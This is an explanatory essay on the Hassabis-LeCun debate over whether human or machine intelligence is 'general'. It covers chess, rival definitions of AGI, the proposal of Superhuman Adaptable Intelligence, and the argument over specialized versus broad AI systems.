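In the Turing machine sense, humans are as good at chess as any computer, because a person with enough paper could carry out a chess program by hand. Turing did this in 1952 with a program he had helped to write. He took about half an hour over each move, and the program lost. A person examining one position a minute without stopping would need about 380 years to examine as many as Deep Blue did in a second. It's hard to call that playing chess well, so LeCun is right that practical limits matter.

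Machines aren't always more efficient, though. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by only 3½ to 2½ in 1997, although Kasparov could consider at most a few positions a second. Strong players make up for their slow search by recognizing patterns. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the boards from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The skill was specialized for positions that occur in real games, but the master had learned it, and evolution can't have supplied it.

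Goldfeder and colleagues argued that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player ever, is "not objectively good at chess" but only good for a human. Today's programs are much stronger than Carlsen, but comparing him with them still only measures him against other players. An objective standard would be perfect play, and nobody knows what perfect play from the opening position looks like.

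Hassabis accepted that Carlsen, with finite memory and limited time to decide, may not play optimally. He was more impressed that a hunter-gatherer's brain could play so well, or invent the game. LeCun was judging how well people play chess, while Hassabis was pointing to the range of things they can learn or invent, so both could be right.

Legg and Hutter used chess to make a similar point to Hassabis's in 2007. If someone changed the rules, they wrote, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. That contrast is weaker now, because DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, starting from the rules of each. But it needed about 44 million practice games for chess, and a person would have to play roughly 1,500 games a day for eighty years to match that.

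Chess is also a difficult case for the claim, by Goldfeder and colleagues, that people adapt very well "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Nobody evolved to play chess, yet until 1997 the world's best player was a human. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people never reached a high level by computer standards. But that reply returns to the question of performance and doesn't explain how people learned the game as well as they did.

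Hassabis's evidence has a weakness too. People invented chess for other people to play, so it had to be a game that human minds can handle. The same is true of any invention its makers had to understand, and LeCun would say this is why people don't notice their blind spots. Chess also wasn't the work of one brain, since it developed from an Indian game over many centuries and gained the modern queen only in the late 1400s. Its history shows that groups of people can go far beyond what evolution prepared them for, but not that they could learn almost anything.

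Hassabis asks machines for the same kind of evidence. In the 2026 conversation, he said he would want to see an AI system invent a game as elegant as Go, not just find a new strategy for it. He also suggested training a system only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. His answer at the time was "clearly no", and he didn't think current systems were close to AGI. Yet he had already called foundation models approximate Turing machines, so by his own account, being one isn't enough to make a system generally intelligent.

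## How did others respond, and what did LeCun propose instead of AGI?

Few researchers seem to have published detailed arguments about the exchange. The longest reply to Hassabis is a February 2026 paper by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv. They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a goal measured by how fast a system learns new useful tasks. A system that reached SAI would have most of what other people mean by general intelligence, although the term avoids the word "general". They also predict that specialized systems will outperform broad ones, but the evidence for that is mixed.

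### Early responses

An unsigned blog post, *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025), made Hassabis's main point on 17 December, five days before he did. It argues that LeCun can deny general intelligence only by defining "general" to cover all possible problems in all possible universes. The post uses "universality" for competence at every task and "generality" for the ability to become competent in new areas through learning and abstraction. It argues that people have this ability because they revise concepts that fail and offload part of their reasoning to symbols, proofs and tools. This claim is easier to defend than Hassabis's "anything computable" because it doesn't imply that people can learn everything.

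LeCun's view also had support. The psychologist Steven Pinker had already called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He added that he didn't mean *g*, the statistical factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

Much of the argument conflates how general a mind is with how capable it is. An assistant that could do thousands of simple chores and nothing difficult would be very general but not very capable, while a chess program is very capable but only at chess.

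### Why the SAI paper rejects existing definitions

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who co-wrote the paper, had co-hosted the podcast on which LeCun made his original remarks. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that the average educated person can do a wide range of things, from planning to fine movement. The second is that people can specialize in almost any task, from medicine to plumbing. They reject both as circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then treats humans as the model of it. But they admit that the idea of specializing in any task is close to their own proposal.

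They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

A useful definition must be feasible, so that a system could meet it at least in theory. It must also be consistent, so that a definition presented as general really is general, and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

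They apply these tests to Hassabis's definition and several well-known ones. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, proposed his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, set out levels of AGI. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI* in 2025.

| Whose definition | What the system must have or do | Test it fails | The paper's reason |
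|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Do almost any cognitive task that humans can | Consistent | It covers only human tasks, and leaves out physical ones such as walking |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Consistent | Human cognition isn't general, and the goal is too narrow |
| Chollet | Acquire skills efficiently | Consistent | Chollet himself calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
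| Morris and colleagues | Do a wide range of tasks at human level or better | Feasible | Finite resources couldn't support such performance |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Feasible | Finite resources couldn't support strong ability in all computable environments |
| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

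The paper's table also lists OpenAI's wording a second time, where it is credited to Morris and colleagues and rejected as inconsistent. The attribution is probably a mistake, since Morris and colleagues reviewed other people's definitions before giving their own.

No definition of general intelligence could pass both of the first two tests as the authors apply them, because a definition that covers every task isn't feasible and one that covers fewer isn't general. They reject Hassabis's and Hendrycks's definitions on the grounds that humans aren't general, which Hassabis disputes. A reader who thinks humans are general has no reason to accept their rejection of these definitions. In ordinary use, "general" rarely means "unlimited". A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses but sends some patients elsewhere.

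Morris and colleagues count learning new skills among the things a general system does, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), despite the objection that they care more about performance than adaptation. The same survey reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to making generality a choice between "narrow" and "general". They proposed five levels instead, with the whole range of human cognitive tasks at the top. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from February 2026, also allows for gaps in ability, because it treats general intelligence as achieving many goals in many environments rather than as one unified capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues don't consider the possibility that generality comes in degrees, which would let humans be fairly general without being good at everything.

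Hassabis used the word "general" in two ways. In his December post, he called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable. A month later in Davos, he defined AGI by comparison with people. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, quotes him as asking for "all the cognitive capabilities humans can — and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. LeCun had complained on the podcast about this use of "general" to mean "human-level", although Hassabis set the level at the best humans rather than typical ones.

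### What SAI would require

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as an intelligence capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It must also be able to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

They suggest two routes to it. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting missing parts of it. The other is world models, which LeCun's company is developing. The proposed goal therefore suits LeCun's research, though they say SAI doesn't require any particular architecture.

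*AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a Forbes column republished in Machine Learning Times, welcomed SAI as a replacement for a "hazy, overzealous goal". But SAI is at least as ambitious as most versions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching a well-educated adult, while SAI must be able to surpass the best humans at everything they do and learn things no human can.

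The paper also leaves "utility" undefined. It mentions economic value and agreement in society as possible meanings, and says the choice hardly affects its argument. But the choice does affect which tasks count. Number theory had little obvious economic value in 1900, so someone using that standard would have left it out, yet since the 1970s it has been used to protect much of the world's electronic communication.

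Learning speed is also hard to measure. AlphaZero trained at chess for about nine hours, while a grandmaster needs years, but AlphaZero needed far more practice games. Goldfeder and colleagues mention efficiency under realistic resource limits but don't say whether to measure it by time or by number of games. Testers would also have to choose which new tasks to try, and the paper rejects OpenAI's definition because of that same difficulty.

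### Chollet's middle position

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. This deals with part of the problem with measuring speed, because a system that had chess openings built in, or that practised millions of times as much as its rivals, would otherwise look like a fast learner.

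Chollet's view of humans falls between LeCun's and Hassabis's. He says human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", because it depends on built-in assumptions and covers a limited range of tasks. One of his examples is that people are good at finding a short path that visits every dot in a set, but when asked for the longest path, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. Both tasks have a clear structure and can be described in one sentence, so this example is better evidence of human specialization than any count of random functions. But people can learn the simple rule and follow it, which suggests that they can get around some of their specialization once they notice it.

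LeCun and his co-authors call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. They also reject Chollet's advice to measure progress against human intelligence, because machines can surpass people without imitating them. Their disagreement with him about benchmarks has practical consequences, but the name matters little in practice because a machine that could quickly learn any useful task is what many people want from AGI.

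### Will specialized systems beat broad ones?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that folding proteins and folding laundry should be handled by different AI systems. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made large gains by using a design and training aimed at one problem. They add that organisms and firms face trade-offs between breadth and performance, and that training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each, an effect called negative transfer. They also argue that a learner with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many.

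The energy argument assumes that a system has to learn every task separately. But someone who learns to read can use that skill in law, medicine and cookery, so the effort of learning it can't be neatly divided among the three. The paper accepts that learning one task can help with another when the two share structure, so the argument depends on how much structure tasks share.

In a blog post about the paper, Natnael Getahun (2026) objected that limits on organisms and firms needn't apply to AI, because its designers can change its architecture and computing power. He asked why people shouldn't use a single system if it were cheap and really good at both proteins and laundry. LeCun himself doesn't seem opposed to broader models. In *Learning Abstractions*, his published conversation with Manyika, he said that the models that work well for proteins are specialized, but that he hoped for more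 generic ones.

The paper's prediction is also hard to refute. The paper allows that a broad system could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different inputs to different parts of the model. If any broad model that succeeds counts as specialized inside, no result could refute the prediction. Many large models do send different inputs to different parts, but the parts don't necessarily correspond to subjects. In 2024, the developers of one such model, Mixtral, checked whether different parts handled different topics and found no obvious pattern.

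Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a theoretical reason to expect more from broad systems. They study Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts using every possible program, giving shorter programs more weight. Their version can also look up any background information its user has. They proved that a specialized method can predict much better only if its code contains information about the data that the general method lacks. If the general method is given that information too, the specialist's advantage almost disappears. However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and there is only preliminary evidence that today's AI roughly approximates it. The proof therefore answers the claim that the no free lunch theorem rules out a good general learner, but not the argument about limited resources.

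Ebtekar and colleagues also discuss the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge. They note that convolutional networks, the design LeCun is best known for, have largely given way to methods with less built-in structure. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson but distinguish relying on human knowledge of a subject from focusing a system on that subject. They argue that future designers may need to know less about proteins and still get the best results by training a system only on proteins.

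In mathematics, a broad model with some specialized training overtook systems built for mathematics within a year. In 2024, DeepMind tried two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. After people translated the problems into a formal language, the systems solved four of the six, taking up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a version of Gemini, a broad model, solved five of that year's six in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours. The comparison is not quite direct, because the problems differed between the years and DeepMind had given this version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of worked solutions.

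The SAI paper also argues that the errors of large language models grow exponentially with the length of their output. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of permanently ruining an answer, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. But errors aren't necessarily permanent, because if the model or a separate checking program catches a bad step, the model can try another.

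LeCun has better evidence outside mathematics. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that many intellectual tasks are easier for computers than the perception and movement that small children manage. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to evolution, which made people good at whatever they needed to survive, however hard it is to compute. LeCun made a similar point in Davos. Kahn quotes him as saying that language models succeeded "because language is easy", while the world still lacked domestic robots and fully self-driving cars. This supports his view of what is hard for machines, but it's weaker evidence that specialized systems would outperform general ones, because a domestic robot would have to do many different jobs.

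### What "general" means in the *Nature* dispute

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that large language models already have general intelligence. They assumed that humans have it. They called the view that nobody does "coherent and philosophically interesting", but set it aside as too far removed from most discussion of AI. LeCun could therefore reject their assumption about humans without disputing anything they wrote about machines.

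Chen and colleagues use "general" to mean having breadth and depth, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. Breadth is ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth is strong performance within them. They don't require a general mind to be perfect or to do everything, so it could lack, for example, an octopus's ability to control its eight arms independently. Goldfeder and colleagues use a very similar example, echolocation in bats, to argue that humans aren't general.

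They see no sharp threshold for general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them saying that humans clearly have it, while a pocket calculator lacks it "despite superhuman ability at calculations". A blog post, *Turing cycles* (2026), complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that often carries extra requirements, such as the ability to do most paid work.

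Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that breadth on tests isn't enough to make a system general. They argue that it must also be reliable and flexible, and transfer what it knows to new situations. They compare language models to pigeons that psychologists trained to pick out photographs containing people. The pigeons also succeeded with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

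They played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also credited the results mainly to fast search and recombination of existing techniques. Their larger complaint was that the models of the time were unreliable, because they were sensitive to the wording of a prompt and inconsistent outside carefully prepared tests.

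Goldfeder and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues about the importance of having a body. They answered with the Coffee Test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Chen and colleagues don't think general intelligence requires movement, and give the example of Stephen Hawking, who interacted with others almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

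### Later statements by Hassabis and LeCun

In May 2026, Hassabis told Google's developer conference that AGI was possible within five years, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. His colleague Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Gemini, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called the current models AGI, but he thought they still could not learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. In Davos, Hassabis had likewise listed continuous learning and learning from a few examples among the missing abilities, so both men wanted AI to have much the same adaptability as SAI.

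LeCun went further that month and said that current language models aren't intelligent at all. He argued that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and he quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." This standard is stricter than SAI, under which a system can train for a new task as long as it learns quickly. It resembles what Quattrociocchi and colleagues call general intelligence, though LeCun left out "general".
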